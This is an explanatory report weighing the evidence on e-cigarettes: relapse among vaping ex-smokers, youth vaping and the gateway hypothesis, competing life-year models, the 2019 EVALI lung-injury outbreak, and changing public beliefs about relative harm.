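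Ex-smokers could in principle satisfy both camps by giving up vaping later. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the Cochrane review's senior author, describes vaping as a possible step towards quitting nicotine altogether, and her team is reviewing ways to help people stop vaping. But vaping may keep some ex-smokers off cigarettes. *Continuing use of e-cigarettes after stopping smoking and relapse* (Hajek, Przulj and colleagues, 2026) examined participants in the English trial who were not smoking at six months. By one year, 37.6 percent of those in the vaping group had relapsed, compared with 52.2 percent in the nicotine replacement group.

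Hajek and colleagues think vaping probably caused the difference, because the vapes were assigned at random. But they compared only people who were still off cigarettes at six months, and the quitters in the two groups may have differed by then despite the random assignment. They also relied on people's own reports of whether they had smoked. If they are right, though, doctors who press recent quitters to give up vaping too will send some of them back to smoking.

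## Youth vaping, the gateway hypothesis and the balance against adult quitting

Vapes could help many smokers quit and still do more harm than good if enough young people took them up, especially if some went on to smoke. American researchers had worried about this for years before JUUL became popular. By 2019, more than a quarter of US high-school students vaped.

### JUUL

Pax Labs, a San Francisco company, launched JUUL in 2015. Earlier e-cigarettes mostly used free-base nicotine, which irritates the throat at high strengths. JUUL's developers added benzoic acid, which turns the nicotine into a salt. Nicotine salts make a much smoother vapour, so people could use a far stronger liquid without coughing. The liquid in a standard American JUUL pod contained about 59 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre, roughly three times the British legal limit.

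JUUL's device looked like a USB stick and gave off little visible vapour, which made it easy to hide at school. Pods came in flavours such as mango and crème brûlée. The launch campaign used young models, bright colours and parties, and customers also spread the brand on social media. JUUL said it had designed the product for adult smokers and did not want teenagers to use it. The company later agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle claims by American states, without admitting wrongdoing.

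By the end of 2018, JUUL, the e-cigarette brand most popular with teenagers, had about three quarters of e-cigarette sales in the shops that market researchers tracked. That December Altria, the maker of Marlboro and the largest cigarette company in America, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of the company. For years before the deal, the abstinence camp had warned that cigarette companies would use vapes to find new customers.

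JUUL was awkward for supporters of switching too. They had wanted an e-cigarette that satisfied smokers, and JUUL came much closer to a cigarette than the early models. But the smooth, strong dose of nicotine that suited smokers also made it easy for teenagers who had never smoked to become addicted.

### What the surveys show

The US government measures teenage vaping with the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which counts students as current users if they used a product at least once in the past 30 days. These are its results for high-school students:

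| Year | Vaped | Smoked cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | 15.8% |
| 2015 | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| 2017 | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 5.8% |
| 2023 | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 7.1% | 1.8% |

After youth vaping peaked in 2019, JUUL withdrew most of its flavours, Congress raised the legal age for buying tobacco products to 21, and the pandemic closed schools. The number of middle and high school students who vaped fell from 5.4 million in 2019 to 1.6 million in 2024, according to the American Lung Association's *Vaping Among High School Students Declines*. In 2025 it was about 1.4 million.

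Both camps accept that youth tobacco use has fallen. Glantz (2026), in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA’s permissive policy*, agrees that overall use is still declining. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *National Survey Shows Long-Term Drop in Youth Tobacco Use* (2026) calls the low smoking rate "a remarkable public health success story", but points out that vaping did not fall significantly between 2024 and 2025.

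*E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) reports that 27.5 percent of current young vapers vaped every day and 89 percent used flavours other than tobacco. Almost two thirds had used Geek Bar, a Chinese brand, while JUUL was no longer among the five most popular brands. The survey sampled 23,630 students, but only 36 percent of the selected schools took part, so the figures are less exact than the sample size suggests.

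Britain had no peak in youth vaping like America's. ASH's *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products* (2026) puts the share of 11- to 17-year-olds who currently vape at 0.8 percent in 2013, 3.2 percent in 2021, 7.6 percent in 2023 and 6.4 percent in 2026. Most of those who vape have also smoked. Among children who have never smoked, only 1.4 percent vape.

The British figures on smoking are less reassuring than the American ones. The share of British children who smoke, including those who also vape, fell from 5.9 percent in 2013 to 3.0 percent in 2021, but was 5.4 percent in 2025 and 4.8 percent in 2026. The share who had ever tried a cigarette rose from 14 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in 2025, then fell to 18 percent. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the survey covers fewer than 3,000 children. Even so, an argument that relies on the steep fall in teenage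 smoking in America does not automatically apply to Britain.

### Three explanations

Young people who vape are more likely than others to smoke later. According to the gateway hypothesis, vaping causes some of them to smoke who otherwise would not have. They might become addicted to nicotine and look for a stronger source, or get used to inhaling and holding something to the mouth. According to the common liability hypothesis, the same traits and surroundings lead young people both to vape and to smoke. A teenager who likes risks and has friends who smoke might well try both, in either order, and taking away the vape would not change whether he smoked.

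A third possibility is diversion, in which a teenager who would have smoked takes up vaping instead. All three could happen in the same school. The most important question for policy is whether vaping leads more teenagers to smoke than it diverts from smoking.

### Following young people over time

The best-known evidence for a gateway comes from cohort studies, in which researchers question young people who have never smoked and later check who has started. Soneji, Barrington-Trimis and colleagues combined nine American studies in *Association Between Initial Use of e-Cigarettes and Subsequent Cigarette Smoking Among Adolescents* (2017). In the seven that followed people who had never smoked, 23.2 percent of those who had tried a vape had tried a cigarette by the follow-up, compared with 7.2 percent of those who had not.

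The vapers' odds of starting to smoke (the number who started divided by the number who didn't) were 3.83 times those of the others. Each study then adjusted for some of the traits that might explain the gap, such as age, sex, race, parents' education, impulsivity, rebelliousness, depression, smoking by friends and family, and use of alcohol or other drugs. After adjustment, the pooled odds ratio was still 3.50.

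Other teams keep finding the same result. *Association between electronic cigarette use and tobacco cigarette smoking initiation in adolescents* (O'Brien, Long and colleagues, 2021) looked only at teenagers and found a pooled ratio of about 4. But "ever vaped" and "started smoking" can each mean a single puff. Studies of current vaping are more informative, but the 2017 analysis had only two, with 119 current vapers between them.

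How much of the link between vaping and later smoking remains depends on what researchers adjust for. *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest review, and its team included several members of Cochrane's group on vaping and quitting. In one of the 126 studies it covers, Sun and colleagues analysed a large American survey several times, adjusting for more traits each time. Between the survey's first two rounds, the odds ratio was 5.55 when they adjusted for basic demographic traits and 2.09 when they also adjusted for exposure to smokers, openness to smoking and risky behaviour. In the latest rounds it fell from 4.07 to 1.35, and the remaining link could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues found no clear link once they allowed for a young person's general inclination to use tobacco.

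But adjustment does not always shrink the link. In a British study that had followed children since infancy, those who had vaped by 14 had more than five times the odds of smoking by 17, and adjusting for their backgrounds made almost no difference. Seven of nine studies that compared groups also found the link strongest among young people who had seemed least likely to smoke. Supporters of the gateway hypothesis can argue that these teenagers would not otherwise have smoked. But a teenager who says he has no interest in smoking and then tries a vape may have been more open to smoking than he told the researchers.

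Cohort studies also can't measure diversion, where teenagers vape instead of smoking. Suppose 100 teenagers vape, and 40 of them would have smoked if vapes did not exist. If vaping diverts 20 of those 40 from cigarettes and leads 3 others to start, 23 of the 100 smoke. That is almost exactly the rate in the pooled studies, even though vaping has cut the number of smokers from 40 to 23. There would also be 23 smokers if only 7 of the 100 would otherwise have smoked and vaping had led another 16 to start. A researcher who can compare vapers only with other teenagers can't distinguish these cases without knowing how many of the vapers would have smoked anyway.

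The order in which young people try the products also does not show whether vaping leads them to smoke. In Britain, 66 percent of the children who had tried vapes in 2014 had smoked first. By 2026, 28 percent had smoked first, while 30 percent had vaped first and then smoked. This shift could reflect a growing gateway effect, but it would also occur if vapes became easier to get than cigarettes, so that children who were going to try both came across a vape first.

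### Watching whole populations

If vaping led large numbers of teenagers to smoke, teenage smoking should have risen after vaping spread, or at least stopped falling. In the United States it fell from 15.8 percent of high-school students in 2011 to 1.8 percent in 2025. In 2024, 3.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 24 smoked, according to figures that Cliff Douglas cites. This group had been about 13 to 19 in 2019, at the height of the JUUL craze. Even if all of those smokers had started because of vaping, it would have led fewer young people to smoke than many people feared in 2019.

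The fall in youth smoking does not prove that vapes caused it. Between 2019 and 2025, vaping among high-school students fell by about three quarters and smoking by more than two thirds. If smoking had declined mainly because young people were choosing vapes over cigarettes, it should have risen again when vaping declined. Higher cigarette taxes, changing fashions and fewer parents who smoke could have reduced smoking regardless of vaping, and smoking might have fallen even further without vapes.

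Researchers disagree about whether the fall in youth smoking sped up, even when they use the same survey. Dutra and colleagues found no change in the trend up to 2014. Levy and colleagues, who used several surveys, found that smoking fell two to four times faster after 2014. Harrell and colleagues found a sharp drop of 1.6 percentage points between 2013 and 2014, followed by a slower decline than before. Part of the difficulty is that the same drop in percentage points is proportionally larger when fewer people smoke. A fall of 0.75 points a year from 15 percent is proportionally the same as a fall of 0.4 points a year from 8 percent.

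Better evidence comes from American states that restricted or taxed vapes at different times, because researchers can compare them with states that had not yet acted. Friedman found that banning sales of vapes to minors raised teenage smoking by 0.9 percentage points. Friedman and Pesko found that each extra dollar of tax on vapes raised recent smoking among 18- to 25-year-olds by 3.7 points. These results suggest that when vapes are harder to get, some young people smoke instead. Abouk and Adams, however, found that smoking among students in their last year of school fell by 2 points after sales bans. Dave and colleagues found that smoking rose under age limits, but saw no sign that the increase lasted once the teenagers were old enough to buy vapes.

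Begh and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of whether youth smoking changed as vapes became more or less available. In 12, smoking was clearly lower where vapes were easier to get, and in two it was clearly higher. The rest were inconclusive. The better-designed studies were the most likely to link easier access to less smoking, and the typical effect was one or two percentage points.

Those 12 studies are not fully independent of one another, because several use the same surveys and Michael Pesko, an economist and one of the reviewers, co-wrote at least six of them. He took no part in assessing his own work. The reviewers rated the certainty of all their evidence, from individuals and from populations, as very low, meaning they expect new studies to change their conclusions.

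The cohort studies give parents and doctors good reason to treat a teenager who vapes as likely to try cigarettes, but they are a poor guide to how many fewer teenagers would smoke if vapes disappeared. The population evidence is more useful on that question, and for the United States it counts against a large gateway effect, though not against a small one.

### Putting smokers and teenagers in one sum

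To compare adults who quit with young people who start, researchers need a common unit. The National Academies used years of life gained or lost when they examined the question in 2018. The sum has three parts:

net gain = (extra adult quitters × years each gains) − (extra young smokers × years each loses) − (lasting vapers × years each loses)

A smoker who quits at about 50 gains roughly 6 years of life, while someone who starts young and keeps smoking loses about 9. So, leaving aside any harm from vaping itself, two young people who become long-term smokers lose as many years as three adults who quit at about 50 gain. This comparison counts only people who would not have started or quit smoking without vapes.

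Suppose that vapes lead 100,000 smokers to quit for good at about 50, and that all of them go on vaping. Vapes also turn 20,000 young people into lasting smokers, and another 100,000 who would have used no nicotine vape for life. The table shows the result if vaping does 5 percent of the harm of smoking, the figure that supporters of switching prefer, and if it does a third, the higher estimate based on toxicants in vapers' bodies:

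| | People | Life-years if vaping does 5% of the harm | Life-years if it does a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who quit | 100,000 | +600,000 | +600,000 |
| New lasting smokers | 20,000 | −180,000 | −180,000 |
| Quitters who keep vaping | 100,000 | −30,000 | −200,000 |
| New lasting vapers | 100,000 | −45,000 | −300,000 |
| Net | | +345,000 | −80,000 |

The numbers of people are invented, but they show how the net effect can switch between benefit and harm. With them, the gains and losses cancel out if vaping is 28 percent as harmful as smoking. If vaping is only 5 percent as harmful, the net benefit disappears once vaping leads about 58,000 young people, rather than 20,000, to become lasting smokers.

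The number of extra young smokers can also be negative. If vaping keeps more teenagers from smoking than it leads to smoking, the second part of the sum becomes a gain, and only the harm to long-term vapers counts against e-cigarettes.

### Why two models disagreed

Two teams published models of this kind within six months of each other and reached opposite conclusions. David Levy and colleagues calculated that vapes could prevent 6.6 million early deaths in the United States by 2100, saving 86.7 million years of life. Soneji, Sung and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use*, estimated that Americans would lose 1.5 million years of life from vaping in 2014 alone.

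| | Levy and colleagues | Soneji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they modelled | Most smokers switch within ten years | The effects of vaping in 2014 |
| Adults who quit because of vapes | Enough to cut smoking to 5%, or 10% in a pessimistic version | 2,070 |
| Young people who become lasting smokers because of vapes | No separate number | 168,000 |
| Harm of vaping compared with smoking | 5%, or 40% in the pessimistic version | 5%, then varied from 0 to 100% |
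| Life-years | 86.7 million gained, or 20.8 million | 1.5 million lost |

Levy and colleagues assumed the benefit rather than estimating it. They asked what would happen if smokers switched on a huge scale, and said they were not predicting this. Glantz (2017), in *Assuming ecigs will cut smoking does not prove that ecigs will save*, called the exercise a tautology. When Glantz used Levy's spreadsheet to model an equally fast fall in smoking without vapes, the number of early deaths prevented rose to 7.0 million. Matthew Peters, of Macquarie University in Sydney, added that 15-year-old girls lost years of life in the pessimistic scenario. Few of them smoked yet, so they had less to gain from switching and more to lose from taking up vapes.

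The criticism is fair if people cite the 6.6 million as a forecast, but the model is still useful for showing how much is at stake. If most smokers did switch, it would save millions of years of life, even if vaping were 40 percent as harmful as smoking.

Soneji and colleagues used survey data and published studies. They started with the 3.49 million smokers who vaped and had tried to quit in the past year. They multiplied this number by the extra chance of quitting that vaping gave them, the chance of staying off cigarettes for at least seven years, and the years of life each quitter gained. For young people, they started with the 3.64 million people aged 12 to 29 who had tried vaping but never a cigarette. They multiplied this number by the extra chance of starting to smoke, the chance that someone who started would be smoking daily in their late thirties, and the years of life each daily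 smoker lost.

Soneji and colleagues arrived at a net loss of 1.51 million years of life. Essentially all of this came from 168,000 young people who would take up smoking because of vaping and lose about 9 years each. That figure treats the full odds ratio of 3.50 from the cohort studies as causal. The gain from adults quitting was close to zero because the studies chosen for the model showed almost no effect on quitting. The assumed harm of vaping made little difference because it was applied only to the few adults who quit. Raising it from 5 percent to about 50 percent of smoking's harm increased the loss only to 1.60 million years.

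They also tested other inputs. When they assumed that vaping had no effect on whether young people started smoking, the chance of a net benefit rose from practically nothing to 48 percent. If vaping did cause as much smoking as they believed, smokers who vaped would have to quit at about 2.55 times the rate of those who didn't for the gains to match the losses. Cochrane's best estimate, compared with nicotine replacement, is 1.61. Accepting the trials would therefore reverse their conclusion only if one also doubted the gateway effect or thought that vapes help people the model left out.

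If the odds ratio for starting to smoke were 1.4, as in one of Sun's later comparisons, roughly scaling the model's results would give a loss of around 300,000 years of life instead of 1.5 million. If each lasting quitter gained 6 years, 50,000 of them would offset that loss. The model also counted only smokers who had tried to quit in the past year, as *Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products* objects. Several of its authors worked for tobacco companies, but the point is sound, because some smokers who take up vaping with no plan to quit later stop smoking.

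About 250,000 lasting quitters, or 0.6 percent of the 40 million Americans who then smoked, would offset even the full loss of 1.5 million years. If vaping had helped 1 percent of American smokers quit, the share that Emma Beard and colleagues estimated for England in 2017, that would have been 400,000 people. The years gained would have exceeded the years lost if more than about five in eight of them had stayed off cigarettes. It is far from certain that so many would have, or that Americans in 2014, with the weaker devices of the time, would have quit at the English rate.

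Soneji and colleagues also left out the harm to young people who would vape for decades without ever smoking, which makes vapes look better than they should, and the benefit to teenagers who vaped instead of smoking, which makes vapes look worse. Whether vapes do more good than harm therefore depends mainly on how many smokers quit for good because of them, and on whether they lead more teenagers to smoke than they keep from smoking. The harm of vaping itself matters most when many people who would never have smoked vape for life.

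ASH's *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products among adults* (2026) estimates that 3.3 million adult vapers in Britain have given up smoking and 1.7 million still smoke. About 370,000 children vape, of whom, by ASH's percentages, only around 65,000 have never smoked. These figures favour vapes but don't settle the question, because some of the ex-smokers would have quit anyway, and some of the children who now smoke may have started because they vaped.

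### A smoker now and a child later

Adding up life-years treats a year that a 50-year-old smoker gains as equal to a year that a 14-year-old loses half a century from now, and many people would not weigh them that way. Children can't give informed consent to an addiction, and a government that lets shops sell mango vapes has some responsibility for the children who buy them. It also has a duty to the smoker, who is in far more immediate danger. Even by Soneji and colleagues' estimates, only about one in 22 of the young non-smokers who had tried a vape would become a lasting smoker because of it, whereas cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them.

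Most adult smokers started in their teens, often while cigarette companies were advertising to them, so the argument for protecting children from addiction applies to many of them too. They are also disproportionately poor or mentally ill, which gives people who think governments should help the worst-off first a reason to prioritise them. Those who think governments should above all avoid creating new victims have a reason to prioritise children.

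Good rules can reduce the conflict between protecting children and helping adults quit. In *New data shows 3.3 million ex-smokers used vapes to quit* (2026), the charity ASH asks the British government to stop companies promoting vapes to children without putting smokers off vaping. But some measures, such as flavour bans and high taxes on vapes, can deter smokers as well as children.

The calculation can at least show how much a difference in values would matter. In the example where vaping does 5 percent as much harm as smoking, adults gain 570,000 years and young people lose 225,000. To oppose vapes in that case, someone would have to value a year lost by a young person at more than two and a half times a year gained by an adult. A parent might be more willing to do that than a doctor who treats lung cancer.

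## The 2019 lung injury outbreak and public beliefs about vaping

Vapes can help only smokers who are willing to try them, and many smokers now think vaping is at least as dangerous as smoking. One widely blamed cause is an outbreak in the summer of 2019, when Americans who vaped began to arrive in hospital with failing lungs. American officials advised the public to consider giving up all e-cigarettes before investigators had traced most cases to a thickener in illicit cannabis vapes. The two camps still disagree about whether that advice was prudent.

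### The outbreak

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received its first reports of the lung injuries in August 2019. It later used emergency department records to date the start of the outbreak to June. Patients fell ill over days or weeks, nearly always with breathing trouble and often with stomach symptoms. Almost half needed intensive care. The median age of all patients was 24, while the median age of those who died was 49.5.

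Hospital admissions peaked at 215 in the week of 15 September and then declined steadily, according to Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues' *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping* (2020). By 18 February 2020, states had reported 2,807 people who had been hospitalised or died, 68 of whom had died, according to CDC's *Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping* (2020). The agency then stopped collecting case reports because there were few new patients and investigators had identified the main cause.

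### How investigators found the cause

No test could confirm the illness. Doctors diagnosed it when a patient had vaped in the previous 90 days, a scan showed abnormal patches in the lungs, and neither an infection nor another disease seemed to explain them. The CDC kept this definition broad to avoid missing cases, so the count probably includes some people who had something else.

Most patients had vaped THC, the compound in cannabis that makes people high. Investigators obtained vaping histories for 2,022 patients, of whom 82 percent had used THC products and 57 percent nicotine products, while 14 percent said they had used only nicotine. Of the THC users who said where they got the products, 78 percent relied entirely on informal sources, such as friends, dealers and websites.

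On 5 September 2019, New York's health department announced that its laboratory had found vitamin E acetate in patients' THC products. The laboratory had results for 34 patients, and each had used at least one product that contained it. Vitamin E acetate is an oily ingredient in vitamin pills and skin creams. It is about as thick as THC oil, so illicit sellers could dilute the oil with it and the product would still look pure. It made up half the liquid, on average, in the contaminated products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested. It is much too thick to be useful in nicotine liquid, and the FDA found none in 197 nicotine products linked to patients.

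The timing was also consistent with vitamin E acetate being the cause. None of the 10 products that Minnesota police seized in 2018 contained it, but all 20 THC products they seized in September 2019 did.

Researchers then looked for vitamin E acetate in fluid collected by rinsing part of patients' lungs. The first results, which the CDC reported on 8 November, showed it in all 29 patients (Blount, Karwowski and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak*). In December Blount and Karwowski (2019) extended the work to 51 patients and found it in 48. They found none in 99 healthy people, of whom 52 used no tobacco or vapes, 29 smoked and 18 vaped nicotine. They also tested for other suspected causes, such as plant oils and petroleum distillates, and found almost nothing.

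The three patients without vitamin E acetate may have had other illnesses. One had overdosed on sedatives and an opioid painkiller, another tested positive for a fungal lung infection, and the third had bacterial pneumonia and had been drinking heavily.

However, none of the 99 healthy people in the comparison group reported vaping THC, and researchers had taken most of their samples before 2019. The study therefore shows that vitamin E acetate is not normally present in the lungs, but it can't fully separate the chemical's effect from that of anything else in illicit THC cartridges. Blount and Karwowski acknowledged that vitamin E acetate might only be a marker for the actual cause. That cause would have to occur alongside vitamin E acetate, be in use across the country, and have entered THC products or become much more common in them in 2019. They knew of nothing that met all three conditions.

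They also suggested how vitamin E acetate could damage the lungs. It may disrupt the film of fluid that lets the lungs expand, and heating it may produce ketene, a reactive gas that can irritate them. Later tests in New York added to the evidence implicating vitamin E acetate. It was in at least one sample in 84 percent of the cases where patients handed over a cannabis product, according to *Investigation of Vaping Fluids Recovered From New York State*.

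The main uncertainty concerned the 14 percent who said they had vaped only nicotine. Krishnasamy and colleagues gave three possible explanations: some patients hid their THC use or did not know what they had vaped, some had a different illness, and some were telling the truth. Blount and Karwowski could check the first explanation in a few people. Of 11 patients who denied vaping THC, nine had THC or its by-products in their lung fluid. If the same share of all the nicotine-only patients had used THC, the true proportion would be

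14% × 2/11 ≈ 2.5%

Eleven patients are too few for a reliable estimate, and some may have smoked cannabis rather than vaped it. The CDC was right to say in its last update that other chemicals, including some in nicotine products, might have contributed to some cases. But nicotine vapes are a poor explanation for the outbreak itself. Millions of people had used them for years, so for them to have caused it, something in them would have had to change across the country in mid-2019 and change back within months.

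### What officials told the public

By 26 September 2019, the CDC had counted 805 cases and 12 deaths. It encouraged people to consider refraining from e-cigarettes until investigators found a specific cause, according to AONL's *CDC reports 805 e-cigarette lung injuries, 12 deaths* (2019). New York had named vitamin E acetate as a suspected cause three weeks earlier. By 17 January 2020, the CDC's advice was much narrower. The agency told people not to vape THC, particularly from informal sources, and adults who vaped instead of smoking not to go back to cigarettes.

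Public Health England responded differently, saying in 2019 that the illness "is not a problem linked to long-term use of regulated nicotine vaping products", according to BusinessMirror's *New study reveals lung injuries not caused by nicotine vaping* (2022). Its task was easier than the CDC's because the products that caused the American injuries were illegal in Britain, so it could reassure people who bought their vapes legally.

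Officials had good reason to issue a broad warning in September. People were dying, the number of patients was rising every week, and many had used several products. Some would not admit to using an illegal drug, so officials could not rely on patients' accounts. A warning about THC alone would have left nicotine vapers exposed if a nicotine product had turned out to be involved. Stopping vaping for a few weeks seemed little to ask, at least of people who could do so without smoking.

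Warnings could do much more harm to ex-smokers who relied on vapes. Smoking kills up to half of lifelong smokers, so a warning that sent about 140 people back to cigarettes for good could cause as many deaths as the outbreak did. A warning about "e-cigarettes" may also have failed to reach the people most at risk, because someone who bought a cannabis cartridge from a dealer might not think of it as an e-cigarette.

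Officials could have addressed both concerns by telling people to stop using THC vapes immediately, and by telling nicotine vapers to watch for symptoms but not to smoke instead. A general warning was defensible given what officials knew in early September, but treating the two kinds of vape alike was hard to justify after the November results from patients' lung fluid.

### The name EVALI

In October 2019, when there were 1,299 cases, the CDC named the illness "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury" (EVALI) in guidance for doctors, according to Scientific American's *Vaping-Related Illness Has a New Name*. The name does not mention THC, and most people take "e-cigarette" to mean a nicotine device.

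In August 2021, 75 experts, including seven former presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, asked the CDC to drop the name EVALI. They suggested "adulterated THC vaping associated lung injury" as one replacement. They cited a poll in which two thirds of respondents linked the deaths to "e-cigarettes such as JUUL" and only 28 percent to cannabis vapes. The CDC refused that September, citing uncertainty and the 14 percent of patients who reported vaping only nicotine. This account comes from *Will the CDC Finally Abandon the Damaging Term “EVALI”?*, an opinion piece in Filter, whose publisher has taken grants from JUUL. The piece also reports that the economist Michael Pesko, who led the 2021 request, wrote to the agency again in April 2026.

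Pesko and others had also published an editorial in December 2022 urging the CDC to correct what they saw as exaggerated claims about vaping (Giarratano, 2022, *Public health experts urge US health officials to correct e-cigarette misinformation*). Stanton Glantz called the agency "correct and prudent". In *E-cig advocates criticize CDC for promoting health misinformation with their own misinformation* (2022), Glantz wrote that nicotine vapers had suffered similar lung injuries for years before the outbreak and were still suffering them. Even if that is right, it is a weak defence of the name, because occasional injuries from nicotine vapes and a sudden wave of poisonings from contaminated cannabis oil would be separate problems, and a single name makes it harder to warn people about either.

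### What people believe

Three long-running surveys ask people to compare vaping with smoking. One of them, the US government's Health Information National Trends Survey (HINTS), has asked, "Compared to smoking cigarettes, would you say that electronic cigarettes are…", with answers from "much less harmful" to "much more harmful" and an option for "don't know". The National Cancer Institute's *E-cigarette Perceptions and Experimentation Among US Adults* gives the answers from January to May 2019, just before the outbreak. It reports that 14.8 percent of adults thought e-cigarettes were less harmful, 34.8 percent thought they were just as harmful, 12.4 percent thought they were more harmful and 34.5 percent did not know.

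Wu, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Association of Vaping-related Events with Relative Harm Perceptions of E-cigarettes*, found in the same survey that the share of Americans who considered vapes more harmful than cigarettes rose from 2.8 percent in 2012 to 30.4 percent in 2022, while the share who considered them less harmful fell from 50.7 to 16.7 percent. These percentages differ from the institute's, probably because the paper and the institute count "don't know" answers differently. The series may have ended, since Rodu (2025), in *Hints About Smokers Quitting with E-Cigarettes in National Cancer Institute Survey*, notes that the 2024 survey did not ask about relative harm.

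The Smoking Toolkit Study interviews a new sample of adults in England every month. It asks smokers whether they consider e-cigarettes "more, less, or equally harmful to health" when set against "regular cigarettes". The figures for 2019 come from Tattan-Birch, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Association of the US Outbreak of Vaping-Associated Lung Injury With Perceived Harm*, and the others from Jackson, Tattan-Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Harm Perceptions of E-Cigarettes vs Cigarettes Among Adults Who Smoke*:

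| English smokers who think vapes are | Nov 2014 | Jan–Jul 2019 | Aug–Dec 2019 | Jun 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less harmful | 44.4% | 37.0% | 30.9% | 26.7% |
| Equally harmful | 30.3% | 39.9% | 43.8% | 33.7% |
| More harmful | 10.8% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.3% |
| Don't know | 14.5% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 16.4% |

ASH commissions a yearly online survey of adults in Great Britain. In 2024, ASH changed "regular cigarettes" to "tobacco cigarettes" in the survey's question, because the old wording could imply that a vape was a kind of cigarette. ASH tried both versions that year and got very similar answers.

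| Think vaping is as harmful as smoking or more so | 2013 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 8% | 26% | 37% | 33% | 43% | 56% | 54% |
| Smokers | 10% | 22% | 34% | 32% | 39% | 53% | 52% |

The British surveys differ considerably on how many people believe vaping is at least as harmful as smoking. In early 2019, just over half of the smokers in the Toolkit study believed this, compared with 22 percent in ASH's survey. Differences in interview methods and answer options probably contribute to the gap, so the trend within each survey is more informative than any single figure. In both, beliefs have moved further from the evidence on toxicants, which suggests that vaping is much less harmful than smoking. Health workers are no better informed. In 2026, 52 percent of the 856 health and social care workers who answered ASH's survey thought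 vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

### How much of the shift came from the outbreak

Perceptions of vaping were already worsening before the 2019 outbreak. *Changing Perceptions of Harm of e-Cigarette vs Cigarette Use Among Adults* analysed surveys in which the share of American smokers who thought vapes were less harmful than cigarettes fell from 44.7 percent in 2012 to 33.5 percent in 2017. *Perceived Comparative Harm of Cigarettes and Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* found that perceptions worsened further in 2018, when teenage vaping was in the news.

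The clearest sign that the outbreak had its own effect on beliefs comes from England. The share of smokers who thought vapes were less harmful than cigarettes fell by 7.4 percentage points between late 2014 and the first seven months of 2019. At that pace it would have fallen by less than one point between the two halves of 2019, but it fell by 6.1. The vapes sold in English shops had not changed, and England's health agency said the illness was not a problem with regulated products. Tattan-Birch and colleagues point out that news reports often failed to distinguish THC devices from ordinary e-cigarettes, and this coverage seems to have influenced smokers more than the agency's reassurance did.

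The outbreak's effect is harder to isolate in the United States. In HINTS data, the share of adults who thought vapes were more harmful than cigarettes more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, according to Medical Xpress' *Study shows public perception of e-cigarettes vs. cigarettes harms changed sharply* (2022), but the coronavirus pandemic began in the same interval. Wu and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and tested whether beliefs departed from it after particular events. They found significant changes after the outbreak and after national campaigns against vaping. UT Southwestern's *Is vaping more harmful than smoking cigarettes?* (2026) identifies the main campaign as the FDA's "The Real Cost", which added e-cigarettes to its warnings to teenagers in 2018. That addition and the outbreak came only a year apart, so it is hard to estimate the size of each effect from a survey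 conducted about once a year.

Surveys also differ on how long the effect lasted. In the Toolkit study, the shares of smokers who thought vapes were less harmful or more harmful had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2020. In ASH's survey, the share who thought vapes were at least as harmful stayed at 32 percent in 2021 and 2022, ten points above its 2019 level. The Toolkit study's switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews in April 2020 may have exaggerated the recovery. Jackson and colleagues say the two methods give comparable results, but "don't know" answers jumped in the same quarter as the switch.

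The outbreak can't explain most of the later change in British beliefs about vaping. In ASH's survey, the share of all adults who believed vapes are at least as harmful as cigarettes rose by 11 percentage points between 2019 and 2020, and by 23 points between 2022 and 2025. The second rise came as disposable vapes became popular with teenagers and the press covered the danger to children. In the Toolkit study, the belief that vapes are more harmful than cigarettes grew most among smokers under 35 and did not grow among those over 65.

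### Whether beliefs affect switching

Smokers who think vapes are more dangerous than cigarettes have a reason not to switch. In ASH's 2026 survey, 52 percent of non-vaping smokers who thought vapes were less harmful than cigarettes said they would be interested in a free vape from a health professional, compared with 37 percent of those who thought vapes were equally harmful and 29 percent of those who thought they were more harmful. Among people who had tried to give up vaping, a third of those who considered vapes more harmful had used cigarettes to help them stop, compared with 14 percent of those who considered vapes less harmful.

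Answers like these can't show whether the belief or the behaviour came first. Someone who tried a vape and disliked it may decide afterwards that it was dangerous, and a smoker may find it comforting to think vaping is no better. *Relative Harm Perceptions of E-cigarettes Versus Cigarettes, U.S. Adults, 2018-2020* (Bandi, Asare and colleagues, 2022) leaves the same doubt. It found that between 2019 and 2020 smoking became more common only among Americans who thought vapes were more harmful than cigarettes, and vaping only among those who thought they were less harmful. The National Cancer Institute describes an analysis of 2015 data that found no link between how harmful people thought vapes were and whether they had tried one, though people who thought vapes were less addictive than cigarettes were more likely to have tried them.

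Sales figures avoid some of these problems because they record what people bought. Filter cites an article reporting that vape sales fell sharply during the scare and cigarette consumption immediately rose, both in Massachusetts and nationally. Massachusetts banned the sale of all vapes that autumn, so its figures partly reflect the ban. The national figures are better evidence that some vapers returned to smoking out of fear.

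Fear of vapes could also do some good if it keeps people who have never smoked from starting to vape. But 62 percent of British 11- to 17-year-olds think vaping is at least as harmful as smoking, according to ASH (2026), and some of them vape anyway. A teenager who believes the two are equally dangerous also has less reason to avoid cigarettes.

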